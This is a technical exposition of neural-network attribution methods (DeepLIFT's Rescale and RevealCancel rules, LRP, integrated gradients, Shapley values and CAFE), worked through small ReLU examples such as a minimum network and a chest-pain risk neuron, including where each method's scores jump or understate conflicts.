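With a reference of 0, the same input scores 0. Both scores are correct, because the output at 5 equals the output at 0 but is 10 lower than the output at 20. At $x = 12$, changing the reference from 0 to 20 reverses the sign of the score, from 2 to −8. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to choose a reference by asking what they want to measure differences against.

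Multiplying the gradient at $x = 5$ by the difference from 20 would give a score of 0 because the ReLU is off, as in the saturated network.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation has the same jump

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, also passes credit backward from the output, but without derivatives. It starts by giving the target neuron a relevance equal to its own activation. Each neuron then divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they added to its pre-activation. With $a_i$ for the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ for its weight to neuron $j$ in the next layer, the basic rule is

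$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j.$$

Implementations add a small number ε to the size of the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the rule is usually called ε-LRP.

In the threshold neuron at $x = 12$, the output's relevance and the pre-activation are both 2. The input added 12 to the pre-activation, so it receives a relevance of $12/2 \times 2 = 12$. Below the threshold, there is no relevance to pass back, so the input receives 0. These scores are the same as those from gradient×input, including the jump at the threshold.

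In the 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues proved that the two methods agree in general for networks with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU. The proof works backward through the layers. Let $g_j$ be the derivative of the target with respect to $a_j$, and suppose that $R_j = a_j g_j$ for every neuron in some layer. This holds at the target, where the derivative is 1 and the relevance equals the activation. Since $a_j = f(z_j)$, the rule gives for the layer before

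$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,a_j g_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{f(z_j)}{z_j}\,g_j.$$

For a ReLU, $f(z)/z$ equals the slope, which is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 if it is negative. The last sum is therefore the chain rule for $g_i$, and $R_i = a_i g_i$. Repeating this step down to the inputs gives gradient×input.

Ancona and colleagues reached the same result for ReLU networks in another way, by showing that ε-LRP is backpropagation with each slope $f'(z)$ replaced by $f(z)/z$.

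Sarpong and Commey list the equivalence only for ReLU networks without biases, but the 2016 proof also covers networks with biases if the denominator includes them. Without the bias in the denominator, the input to the threshold neuron would receive $12/12 \times 2 = 2$, and the jump would disappear. But that denominator can be zero while the neuron is active. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 1)$ outputs 1 at (1, 1), where the inputs' contributions cancel.

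With a sigmoid, LRP and gradient×input differ sharply. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 when its pre-activation is close to 0, so $f(z)/z$ is about 50 at $z = 0.01$, while the slope is only 0.25. In 2017 experiments, Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to give meaningful attributions with sigmoid units, and they suspected that these large ratios were the cause.

ε-LRP can also agree with DeepLIFT. Rescale replaces the slope with

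$$\frac{f(z) - f(z^0)}{z - z^0},$$

which equals $f(z)/z$ when $z^0 = 0$ and $f(0) = 0$. Ancona and colleagues point out that this holds at every unit if the network has no biases, the reference is all zeros, and the activation function passes through the origin, as ReLU and tanh do. A zero reference activation is not enough. The threshold neuron has one, but its reference pre-activation is −10, and at $x = 12$ the two methods give 2 and 12.

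In a ReLU network that meets these conditions, ε-LRP gives the same scores as both gradient×input and Rescale. Rescale therefore matches gradient×input, including its sudden jumps.

### Where Rescale still jumps

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) states continuity as an axiom, under which two nearly identical inputs should get nearly identical attributions because the network's predictions for them are also nearly identical. Shrikumar and colleagues argue that DeepLIFT avoids the jumps that biases cause because the difference-from-reference is continuous. Although the difference is continuous, a score is the difference times a multiplier, and the multiplier can jump.

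A neuron without a bias shows this. Let $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$, with reference (0, 0), and compare two inputs that are almost the same:

| Input | $z$ | $h$ | Multiplier of the ReLU | Rescale scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.99) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 and −0.99 | 0.505 and −0.495 |
| (0.99, 1) | −0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.495 and −0.495 |

The output changes by 0.01, but both Rescale scores change by about 1. Summation-to-delta doesn't reveal the jump, because the two changes almost cancel. Integrated gradients gives the same scores as Rescale here. The Shapley values hardly change, because they are averages of differences between outputs and so are continuous whenever the network is. RevealCancel also avoids this jump, though it has others.

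The cause is that the reference pre-activation is exactly 0, the corner of the ReLU. From the corner, the line to any point on the right has slope 1, and the line to any point on the left has slope 0. The multiplier has to jump between these values when $z$ changes sign. If the reference pre-activation is negative, the multiplier is instead

$$\frac{\max(0, z)}{z - z^0},$$

which rises continuously from 0 as $z$ becomes positive. A positive reference pre-activation also gives a continuous multiplier.

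The corner also causes a problem when $\Delta z$ is close to zero and the derivative is used, because the ReLU has no derivative at the corner. At (1, 1), taking the derivative to be 0 gives both inputs a score of 0, while taking it to be 1 gives scores of 1 and −1. Both pairs of scores sum to zero, which is the change in the output.

In a network of weighted sums and continuous one-input nonlinearities, with a fixed reference, Rescale guarantees that the scores are continuous in the input if every nonlinearity has a derivative at its reference pre-activation. For ReLU networks, this means that no unit's reference pre-activation may be exactly 0. Even under these conditions, gradient×input can jump wherever a ReLU switches on or off, as it does in the threshold neuron.

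In practice, a reference close to the corner is almost as bad as one exactly on it, because the scores are continuous but can still change very fast. Just past the corner, the multiplier changes by $1/|z^0|$ per unit of pre-activation. This rate is 0.1 in the threshold neuron, but would be 1,000 if the reference pre-activation were −0.001. Adding a bias of −0.001 to the two-input neuron makes its scores continuous, but they are still 0.9 and −0.891 at (1, 0.99) and zero at (0.99, 1).

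### A 2026 result on activation boundaries

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, examine the stability of DeepLIFT and several other methods using four axioms:

- **A1, stability under small perturbations:** a small change in the input changes the scores by at most a fixed multiple of its size.
- **A2, redundancy-collapse consistency:** when two features come to carry the same information, the scores should agree with those obtained after merging them.
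- **A3, smooth evolution:** small changes to the model, such as those between training checkpoints, should cause only small changes in the scores.
- **A4, distributional robustness:** average scores should be similar for similar distributions of inputs.

They prove that DeepLIFT violates A2 in general but satisfies A1, A3 and A4 away from activation boundaries, which are the points where a unit such as a ReLU switches on or off.

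The proof for A1 considers a region of inputs in which no unit switches, and writes the scores there as $M(x - x^0)$ with a constant matrix of multipliers $M$. This is correct if the reference lies in the same region, but not in general. The threshold neuron is on at both $x = 12$ and $x = 13$, yet its multiplier is 2/12 at $x = 12$ and 3/13 at $x = 13$. With a constant multiplier of 1/6, the score would rise by 1/6 between these inputs, but it actually rises by 1. The conclusion still holds because Rescale multipliers vary smoothly inside such a region, but the bound needs a larger constant.

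The result doesn't settle whether scores jump at the boundaries themselves. The threshold neuron's scores don't jump at its boundary, $x = 10$, but the two-input neuron's scores do jump at its boundary. The reference pre-activation explains the difference, but it is not part of the proposition. The argument for A4 is also narrower than the axiom. It shows that the average change in the scores vanishes as random noise around one input shrinks, but it doesn't compare two distributions of inputs.

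The counterexample for A2 is a linear model, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with unequal weights. If the weights are 3 and 1 and both inputs equal 1, DeepLIFT gives scores of 3 and 1, although the inputs carry the same information. Gradient×input, integrated gradients and the Shapley value with a zero reference give the same scores. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the attribution, because the scores correctly describe how this model uses its inputs but would be a poor guide to how much information each input contains. When Sengupta and colleagues duplicated a sensor channel in data on human activity, DeepLIFT also split the credit, giving 0.38 to the original and 0.36 to the copy.

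The paper's measurements of stability under noise are hard to interpret because it labels them inconsistently. The main table lists DeepLIFT's drift, for which higher is worse, as 0.9976 on brain recordings, 0.9944 on human activity data and 0.9966 on Norwegian electricity demand. The paper converts a drift of $\Delta$ into a reliability score of $1/(1+\Delta)$, so DeepLIFT would score only about 0.5 out of 1. However, the appendices quote integrated gradients' numbers from the same columns as reliability scores, for which higher is better. Read that way, DeepLIFT's numbers would make it almost perfectly stable. The second reading fits the paper's description of DeepLIFT as robust to noise and its score of 0.98 in a separate test on synthetic causal data. The numbers are averages over random noise, though, so they could hide large jumps at a few inputs near a boundary.

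## A network that computes a minimum: separating positive and negative parts with RevealCancel

A network with a single ReLU can compute the smaller of two numbers. Shrikumar and colleagues use one to show where Rescale can mislead, and they offer RevealCancel as the remedy:

$$z = i_1 - i_2, \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z), \qquad o = i_1 - h.$$

If $i_1$ is the larger input, $h$ is the excess $i_1 - i_2$, and subtracting it from $i_1$ leaves $i_2$. If $i_2$ is larger, the ReLU is off and the output is $i_1$. Either way, $o = \min(i_1, i_2)$. Let the reference be (0, 0) and the actual input (3, 1):

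| Quantity | On the reference (0, 0) | On the input (3, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i_1$ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| $i_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $z$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $h$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $o$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The output rises by 1, and the two scores have to add up to 1.

### Rescale credits only the smaller input

The Rescale multiplier of the ReLU is $\Delta h/\Delta z = 2/2 = 1$. The input $i_1$ reaches the output by two paths, one direct and one through $h$, and they cancel:

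$$m(i_1, o) = 1 + 1 \times 1 \times (-1) = 0, \qquad C(i_1, o) = 0 \times 3 = 0.$$

The input $i_2$ has only the path through $h$:

$$m(i_2, o) = (-1) \times 1 \times (-1) = 1, \qquad C(i_2, o) = 1 \times 1 = 1.$$

Rescale therefore gives scores of (0, 1). Gradient×input gives the same scores, because the ReLU is on at (3, 1) and the derivatives are also 0 and 1. Integrated gradients does too, because $i_1$ is three times $i_2$ at every point on the straight line between (0, 0) and (3, 1), so the ReLU stays on and the gradient is always (0, 1).

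Guided backpropagation also credits only one input, but that input is $i_1$. The method discards the signal from the output to the ReLU because it is negative (−1), leaving only the direct path from $i_1$. It would credit $i_1$ regardless of which input is smaller, including at (1, 3).

At (1, 3), Rescale gives (1, 0), since the ReLU is now off and has a multiplier of 0. The credit always goes to the smaller input, so a small change in nearly equal inputs can make the scores jump, from (0, 1) at (1.01, 1) to (1, 0) at (1, 1.01). The previous section described this jump, which occurs when a ReLU's reference pre-activation lies exactly at its corner. At (1, 1), where $\Delta z$ is zero, the usual choice of 0 for the derivative at the corner gives (1, 0).

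Shrikumar and colleagues object to how Rescale arrives at these scores. At (3, 1), it credits $i_2$ with lowering $h$ by 1, from 3 to 2. But if $i_1$ were 0, $h$ would already be 0 and $i_2$ could not lower it. So the effect of $i_2$ depends on $i_1$, but a score of 0 for $i_1$ hides that dependence.

### RevealCancel as a game with two players

RevealCancel first groups the terms of $\Delta z$ by sign. The positive part $\Delta z^+$ is the sum of the terms that raise the pre-activation, and the negative part $\Delta z^-$ is the sum of those that lower it. In the minimum network, $i_1$ adds 3 and $i_2$ adds −1, so $\Delta z^+ = 3$ and $\Delta z^- = -1$.

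Rescale looks only at the total of 2 and applies one multiplier to both parts. RevealCancel asks how much each part changes the unit's activation, both on its own and after the other part is in place. For a unit $h = f(z)$ with reference pre-activation $z^0$, it sets

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta h^+ = {}& \tfrac12\big[f(z^0 + \Delta z^+) - f(z^0)\big] \\
&+ \tfrac12\big[f(z^0 + \Delta z^- + \Delta z^+) - f(z^0 + \Delta z^-)\big],
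\end{aligned}$$

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta h^- = {}& \tfrac12\big[f(z^0 + \Delta z^-) - f(z^0)\big] \\
&+ \tfrac12\big[f(z^0 + \Delta z^+ + \Delta z^-) - f(z^0 + \Delta z^+)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

This is the two-player Shapley formula from the first section. The players are $\Delta z^+$ and $\Delta z^-$, and the payoff is the change in the unit's activation. The two values add up to $\Delta h$, so the rule satisfies summation-to-delta. Each part then gets its own multiplier:

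$$m(z^+, h^+) = \frac{\Delta h^+}{\Delta z^+}, \qquad m(z^-, h^-) = \frac{\Delta h^-}{\Delta z^-}.$$

For the minimum at (3, 1), we need the ReLU's output in four situations:

| Parts included | Pre-activation | $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Positive only | 3 | 3 |
| Negative only | −1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The positive part raises $h$ by 3 if it comes first and by 2 if it comes second. The negative part has no effect if it comes first, because $h$ is already 0, and lowers $h$ by 1 if it comes second:

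$$\Delta h^+ = \tfrac12 \times 3 + \tfrac12 \times 2 = 2.5, \qquad \Delta h^- = \tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac12 \times (-1) = -0.5.$$

The multipliers are $2.5/3 = 5/6$ for the positive part and $(-0.5)/(-1) = 1/2$ for the negative part. Continuing to the output gives

$$\begin{aligned}
m(i_1, o) &= 1 + 1 \times \tfrac56 \times (-1) = \tfrac16, & C(i_1, o) &= \tfrac16 \times 3 = 0.5, \\
m(i_2, o) &= (-1) \times \tfrac12 \times (-1) = \tfrac12, & C(i_2, o) &= \tfrac12 \times 1 = 0.5.
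\end{aligned}$$

The two inputs receive equal credit. For any non-negative inputs, the same calculation gives each a score of $\tfrac12\min(i_1, i_2)$. These scores do not jump when one input becomes larger than the other.

RevealCancel often agrees with Rescale. If all the terms of $\Delta z$ have the same sign, only one of the two parts is nonzero, and it gets the whole of $\Delta h$. In the saturated network, both inputs lower the pre-activation, so at (1, 1) RevealCancel gives each input ½, as Rescale does. The threshold neuron has only one input, so its scores don't change either. The rules also agree if all four pre-activations lie on the same straight stretch of $f$, because each part then has the same effect whether it is added first or second.

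### The signed Linear rule

In a deeper network, the parts $\Delta h^+$ and $\Delta h^-$ enter further weighted sums, and DeepLIFT has to keep track of them. Every neuron $x_i$ therefore has a positive and a negative part, with $\Delta x_i = \Delta x_i^+ + \Delta x_i^-$. For a network input, one part is the whole difference and the other is zero. In a weighted sum $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, let the indicator $p_i$ be 1 if the term $w_i\,\Delta x_i$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and let the indicator $n_i$ be 1 if the term is negative and 0 otherwise. Shrikumar and colleagues then divide $\Delta y$ into

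$$\Delta y^+ = \sum_i p_i\,w_i\,\Delta x_i, \qquad \Delta y^- = \sum_i n_i\,w_i\,\Delta x_i.$$

Substituting the two parts of $\Delta x_i$ gives four contributions:

$$\begin{aligned}
C(x_i^+, y^+) &= p_i\,w_i\,\Delta x_i^+, & C(x_i^-, y^+) &= p_i\,w_i\,\Delta x_i^-, \\
C(x_i^+, y^-) &= n_i\,w_i\,\Delta x_i^+, & C(x_i^-, y^-) &= n_i\,w_i\,\Delta x_i^-.
\end{aligned}$$

The multiplier is $w_i$ where the indicator is 1, and 0 elsewhere. If the positive and negative parts of $y$ have the same multiplier to the target, separating them makes no difference and the result is the plain Linear rule.

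Both parts of a neuron go into the same side of the next sum, positive or negative, because the indicator depends on the sign of the neuron's whole term. In the minimum network, $h$ has parts of 2.5 and −0.5 and enters the output with weight −1. Its whole term is −(2.5 − 0.5) = −2, so both parts go into $\Delta o^-$, contributing −2.5 and +0.5. The direct term from $i_1$ gives $\Delta o^+ = 3$, so the total is 3 − 2 = 1.

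If $\Delta x_i$ is exactly zero, neither indicator is 1. With a multiplier of 0, no credit would pass through the neuron, even though its parts may be nonzero. This happens for the minimum at (1, 1), where the ReLU outputs 0 on both the reference and the input, but RevealCancel gives it parts of ½ and −½. A multiplier of 0 from $h$ to $o$ would leave only the direct path, and the scores would be 1 and 0.

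DeepLIFT instead uses half the weight for each side:

$$m(x_i^\pm, y^+) = m(x_i^\pm, y^-) = 0.5\,w_i \qquad \text{if } \Delta x_i = 0.$$

In the minimum network, both sides of $o$ count equally towards the output, so the two multipliers of −0.5 combine to −1. The scores are 1 − ½ = ½ for $i_1$ and ½ for $i_2$, consistent with the scores nearby.

Sorting by the sign of the whole term can create its own jumps in deeper networks. Suppose a neuron $s = a - b$ feeds $k = \mathrm{ReLU}(s + d - e)$, with all reference values zero, $b = 1$, $d = 2$ and $e = 1$. If $a$ is just above 1, then $s$ is slightly positive, and both its parts, $a$ and $-b$, go to the positive side of $k$'s pre-activation. The multiplier there is about 0.75, so $a$ and $b$ score about 0.75 and −0.75. If $a$ is just below 1, both parts go to the negative side, where the multiplier is 0.5, and the scores are about 0.5 and −0.5.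 The output is close to 1 in both cases. At exactly $a = 1$, the half-weight rule gives the midway scores, 0.625 and −0.625.

### What the rule costs

Rescale uses only $f(z^0)$ and $f(z)$, which DeepLIFT already has from the forward passes. RevealCancel also needs $f(z^0 + \Delta z^+)$ and $f(z^0 + \Delta z^-)$, two extra evaluations per nonlinear unit regardless of how many inputs it has. Evaluating a ReLU takes little computation, so most of the additional work is splitting every weighted sum by sign and carrying two multipliers per neuron through the backward pass. This is still far less computation than exact Shapley values require. For a single unit with ten inputs, they need $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ values of $f$, while RevealCancel needs four.

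According to kundajelab, RevealCancel is not easy to implement by overriding gradient operators, the usual shortcut for Rescale. An override at a ReLU has access to the total pre-activation and returns one number, but RevealCancel needs the sign of every term in the sum. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) describes an R package that instead rebuilds the network layer by layer and offers both rules.

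The 2017 paper is the safer source for programming the rule, because two later papers misprint the formulas. Koenen and Wright explain the rule correctly in words, but the last term of their formula contains the wrong part of the pre-activation. Taken literally, the formula gives each part half of $\Delta h$, and the scores for the minimum at (3, 1) become 2 and −1. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez (2019), in *ISeeU*, print multipliers that divide $\Delta h^+$ and $\Delta h^-$ by themselves. Both multipliers would then be 1, which gives (0, 1) again. Both incorrect pairs still add up to 1. The *ISeeU* results, on a network that predicts deaths in intensive care, don't depend on the misprint because the study used the DeepLIFT authors' software.

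### How close RevealCancel comes to Shapley values

At (3, 1), RevealCancel gives the exact Shapley values of the minimum because the positive and negative parts of the pre-activation each contain only one input. It also gives exact Shapley values for any network with one layer of nonlinear units and a weighted sum as its output, as long as each unit has at most one input in each part. When several inputs share a part, the scores are only approximate.

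Take $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - c)$ at (1, 1, 1) with a reference of zero. The pre-activation and the output both rise from 0 to 1, so the Rescale multiplier is 1. For RevealCancel, the positive part is 2 and the negative part is −1:

$$\Delta h^+ = \tfrac12 \times 2 + \tfrac12 \times (1 - 0) = 1.5, \qquad \Delta h^- = \tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac12 \times (1 - 2) = -0.5.$$

The inputs $a$ and $b$ divide 1.5 between them in proportion to their terms, which gives each 0.75, and $c$ gets −0.5.

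The exact Shapley values treat all three inputs as players, which gives six orders. If $c$ comes first, which happens in two orders, it has no effect because $h$ is already 0. In the other four, at least one of $a$ and $b$ is already in place and $c$ lowers $h$ by 1. Its Shapley value is therefore −4/6, or about −0.667. The remaining 1.667 goes equally to $a$ and $b$.

| Rule | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Sum |
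|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| RevealCancel | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.833 | 0.833 | −0.667 | 1 |

RevealCancel treats $a$ and $b$ as a block, so it leaves out the orders in which $c$ comes between them. Its scores are off by a total of 1/3, compared with 2/3 for Rescale.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) treats both rules as cases of a "k-partition approximation", which sorts a unit's inputs into $K$ groups, computes the exact Shapley value of each group, and divides it among the members in proportion to their terms. Rescale uses one group and RevealCancel uses two. More groups would allow more accurate rules, but the number of evaluations grows as $2^K$. In the example above, using three groups would put each input in its own group and give the exact answer, but would require eight evaluations of $f$ instead of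 four.

Two groups are not always more accurate than one, however. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019), which relates both rules to DeepSHAP, is careful to describe RevealCancel's estimate as only "ideally closer" to the Shapley values. We can test this by giving the ReLU more inputs, all equal to 1, with weights of 1 or −1 and twice as many positive terms as negative ones. Each cell of the table contains the score of one positive input and one negative input:

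| Inputs | Rescale | RevealCancel | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positive, 1 negative | 1 and −1 | 0.75 and −0.5 | 0.833 and −0.667 |
| 4 positive, 2 negative | 1 and −1 | 0.75 and −0.5 | 0.867 and −0.733 |
| 6 positive, 3 negative | 1 and −1 | 0.75 and −0.5 | 0.887 and −0.774 |

With nine inputs, Rescale is closer to the Shapley values than RevealCancel, and the gap widens as the number of inputs grows. When inputs are added in a random order, the positive and negative ones are well mixed, so the pre-activation rises fairly steadily and the ReLU is off only near the start. With very many small inputs, the path from the reference to the input comes close to the straight line that integrated gradients follows, and for a single unit that line gives the Rescale scores. RevealCancel uses only the two extreme orders, in which all the positive inputs are added before any negative ones,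 or the reverse.

The 2017 paper introduces RevealCancel as an improved approximation of the Shapley values. It is an improvement for the minimum and for units where one or two large terms dominate each side, but it may not be for a unit with many similar inputs, as in the last row of the table.

A more algebraic comparison leads to the same conclusion. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) expands a function around the reference into a sum of products of the inputs' differences. A product of several inputs is an interaction, because it vanishes if any of them is at its reference value. Attribution methods differ in how they divide these terms. For $f(z) = z^3$ with $z = a + b - c$ and reference zero, the expansion includes $3a^2b$, $-3a^2c$ and $-6abc$. If all three inputs are positive, $a$ and $b$ are on the positive side and $c$ is on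 the negative side, and the methods divide these terms as follows:

| Term | Rescale and integrated gradients | RevealCancel | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3a^2b$ | ⅔ to $a$, ⅓ to $b$ | ⅔ to $a$, ⅓ to $b$ | ½ to each |
| $-3a^2c$ | ⅔ to $a$, ⅓ to $c$ | ½ to each | ½ to each |
| $-6abc$ | ⅓ to each | ¼ to $a$, ¼ to $b$, ½ to $c$ | ⅓ to each |

Rescale and integrated gradients divide a term in proportion to the inputs' exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally among the inputs involved. RevealCancel splits a mixed term equally between the positive and negative inputs, then divides each half in proportion to the exponents, as *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) also found. RevealCancel therefore matches the Shapley value for $-3a^2c$ but not for $-6abc$, where Rescale matches it exactly. A ReLU has no Taylor expansion across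 its corner, so this analysis applies directly only to smooth units.

### The dispute over the minimum

Shrikumar and colleagues call the calculation behind the one-sided scores misleading because a minimum depends on both inputs. kundajelab also lists the minimum among the failure cases that RevealCancel was designed to handle.

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function at the input (1, 3), where integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input and the Shapley value gives ½ to each. They call the first input the "critical variable" because it alone sets the output, but say only that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective".

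The two answers are useful for different purposes. A workshop with three bicycle frames and one saddle can complete one bicycle. Its owner needs to know that saddles are the bottleneck, because a fourth frame would not help. The scores (0, 1) show this. RevealCancel's scores of (0.5, 0.5) do not, because they would be the same with 100 frames and one saddle, or with one frame and three saddles.

But a score of 0 for the frames suggests that they are irrelevant, even though no bicycle can be built without them, and kundajelab tells users to look for unimportant inputs among the scores near zero. Setting either input of the minimum network to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so someone who used the Rescale scores to decide which input to discard would lose the whole output. The equal scores are safer for that purpose. They are also more stable when the inputs are nearly equal, because a tiny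 change can then move all of Rescale's credit from one input to the other.

The disagreement also depends on the reference. With a reference of (2, 0) instead of (0, 0), the workshop starts with two frames, and the input adds one frame and one saddle. The ReLU's pre-activation is 2 on the reference, 3 with the positive part alone, 1 with the negative part alone and 2 with both. The unit stays on in all four cases, so Rescale, RevealCancel and the Shapley value all give (0, 1). The saddle gets all the credit because the workshop already had enough frames for one bicycle and lacked only a saddle.

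Sundararajan and colleagues also object that computing Shapley values means running the network on mixtures of the input and the reference, which may be unlike anything in the training data. They suspect that this could produce artefacts. RevealCancel never runs the whole network on a mixture, but it evaluates each unit with only its positive or only its negative terms. In the minimum network, the resulting pre-activations correspond to the inputs (3, 0) and (0, 1). Deeper in a trained network, a unit's positive and negative terms may depend on the same pixels, and there may be no image that produces one set without the other. The rule then assigns credit based on how the unit would respond in a situation that cannot arise. Where weak inputs are mostly noise, Shrikumar and colleagues themselves prefer Rescale.

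## A neuron whose inputs cancel out: how much of a suppressed effect to report

In the minimum network, the output rose by 1 and the rules disagreed about how to divide the rise. They can also disagree when the output doesn't change at all. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, a paper they revised in 2025, illustrate this with a single neuron that estimates the risk of a heart attack:

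$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.9\,x_1 - x_2).$$

The input $x_1$ is 1 if the patient has chest pain. The input $x_2$ is 1 if the pain gets worse with breathing and movement, which makes a cardiac cause less likely. The reference is (0, 0) and the patient has both symptoms:

| Symptoms present | Pre-activation | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Chest pain only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Breathing sign only | −1 | 0 |
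| Both | −0.1 | 0 |

The Rescale multiplier is $0/(-0.1) = 0$, so both inputs score 0. Gradient×input and integrated gradients also give (0, 0), because the ReLU is off at the input and all along the line from the reference. A doctor who saw only these scores might conclude that neither symptom had affected the network's output.

RevealCancel treats the positive part of 0.9 and the negative part of −1 as two players:

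$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12(0.9 - 0) + \tfrac12(0 - 0) = 0.45, \qquad \Delta y^- = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(0 - 0.9) = -0.45.$$

Each part contains one input, so the scores are 0.45 for chest pain and −0.45 for the breathing sign. Both this pair and Rescale's add up to 0, as summation-to-delta requires.

### Counteraction, conflict and underreporting

By the standard of Dejl and colleagues, 0.45 is still too low. They start by defining when one set of inputs, $C$, counteracts another, $C'$. With $F(S)$ and $N$ as in the Shapley formula, $C$ counteracts $C'$ if

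$$\frac{F(N) - F(N \setminus C)}{F(N \setminus C) - F(N \setminus (C \cup C'))} < 0.$$

The denominator is the effect of adding $C'$ while $C$ is absent, and the numerator is the effect of then adding $C$. A negative ratio means that adding $C$ moves the output in the opposite direction from $C'$. When $C$ is the breathing sign and $C'$ is chest pain, the ratio is $(0 - 0.9)/(0.9 - 0) = -1$. Chest pain does not counteract the breathing sign, because the breathing sign has no effect on its own to reverse. Two sets are in conflict if either counteracts the other.

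The magnitude of a counteraction is the smaller of the numerator and the denominator in absolute value. It measures how much of an effect the opposing inputs reverse. The conflict magnitude is the larger of the two directions' magnitudes, here 0.9. In the minimum network's ReLU at (3, 1), the second input removes 1 of the 3 units that the first would have produced, so the conflict magnitude is 1.

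An attribution method underreports a conflict if the counteracted set's total score is smaller in size than the conflict magnitude, or if the two sets' scores do not have opposite signs. It hides the conflict if the counteracted set scores exactly 0 or the signs are not opposite. Rescale therefore hides the conflict between the two symptoms. RevealCancel reveals it but underreports it, because the counteracted set's score is 0.45 in size and the conflict magnitude is 0.9. A conflict is minimal if no smaller sets would produce it, and a method is "locally conflict-aware" if it never underreports a minimal conflict at any individual unit.

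This test doesn't limit the size of the scores. Scores of 5 and −5 would pass it and also add up to 0, although neither symptom can change the output by more than 0.9.

### Why the Shapley value fails the same test

The score of 0.45 is the exact Shapley value of chest pain in this neuron, not an approximation error, so exact Shapley values understate the conflict too.

The different answers correspond to different orders of adding the symptoms. If chest pain is added first, it raises the output by 0.9, and the breathing sign then lowers it by 0.9. If the breathing sign is added first, neither symptom changes the output. The conflict-aware scores of (0.9, −0.9) match the first order, Rescale's scores match the second, and RevealCancel averages the two.

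A doctor who wants to know what the breathing sign suppressed should see 0.9, the risk score that chest pain alone would have produced. But giving chest pain a score of 0.9 misleadingly suggests that the output would change without the pain, when it would still be 0. Someone who wants one number to reflect both the 0.9 and the 0 has a reason to prefer their average, 0.45. Rescale's scores of 0 are suitable when the suppressed inputs are mostly noise.

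### How CAFE works

Dejl and colleagues propose Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations (CAFE). DeepLIFT gives each input one signed score, while CAFE gives it a positive score and a negative score, both recorded as non-negative amounts. Subtracting the negative score from the positive one gives a net score, which users can compare with the scores of other methods.

During the forward pass, CAFE carries a positive and a negative total for every neuron. At a weighted sum, a positive weight keeps each total on its own side and a negative weight swaps them. Biases enter the totals as if they were inputs. At a nonlinear unit, CAFE calculates two estimates of how much of each total passes through:

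- The linear estimate uses the line between the unit's reference and actual activations, as Rescale does, and so covers only effects that remain visible in the output.
- The peak estimate also includes effects that the positive or negative inputs would have had without the other side.

The user chooses a constant $c$ between 0 and 1, and CAFE combines the estimates as $(1 - c) \times \text{linear} + c \times \text{peak}$. A backward pass then distributes the output's two totals among the inputs and biases. For the heart-attack neuron, the linear estimate is 0 and the peak estimate is 0.9 on each side, so the net scores are $0.9c$ and $-0.9c$. These match Rescale's scores at $c = 0$ and RevealCancel's at $c = 0.5$, and they show the full conflict at $c = 1$. Dejl and colleagues prove that CAFE with $c = 1$ and a zero reference is locally conflict-aware for ReLU networks.

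The match with RevealCancel at $c = 0.5$ disappears when the neuron switches on. With chest pain fixed at 1, we can vary the breathing sign slightly around the switching point of 0.9:

| $x_2$ | $y$ | Rescale | RevealCancel | CAFE, $c = 0.5$ | CAFE, $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.9 and −0.89 | 0.455 and −0.445 | 0.9 and −0.89 | 0.9 and −0.89 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.45 and −0.45 | 0.45 and −0.45 | 0.9 and −0.9 |

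Rescale hides the conflict only when the neuron is off, and its scores jump at the point where the neuron turns on. CAFE with $c = 0.5$ halves the jump, while RevealCancel and CAFE with $c = 1$ avoid it.

The explicit bias scores also change what an input's score means. For the threshold neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ at $x = 12$, CAFE gives the same scores as gradient×input, 12 for $x$ and −10 for the bias. These add up to 2, which is DeepLIFT's score for $x$, but the comparison is now with a network whose biases are all zero. Scoring biases separately helps when a bias drives the prediction.

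### What separate scores add, and where they mislead

Separate scores can reveal conflicts that net scores miss for any value of $c$. Dejl and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs 1 when two binary inputs are equal and 0 when they differ. One such network is

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

At (1, 1), each input raises one hidden unit's pre-activation and lowers the other's. RevealCancel gives each input ½ from one unit and −½ from the other, so both inputs score 0, which is also their Shapley value. CAFE's net scores are 0 too, but with $c = 1$ it reports a positive score of 1 and a negative score of 1 for each input.

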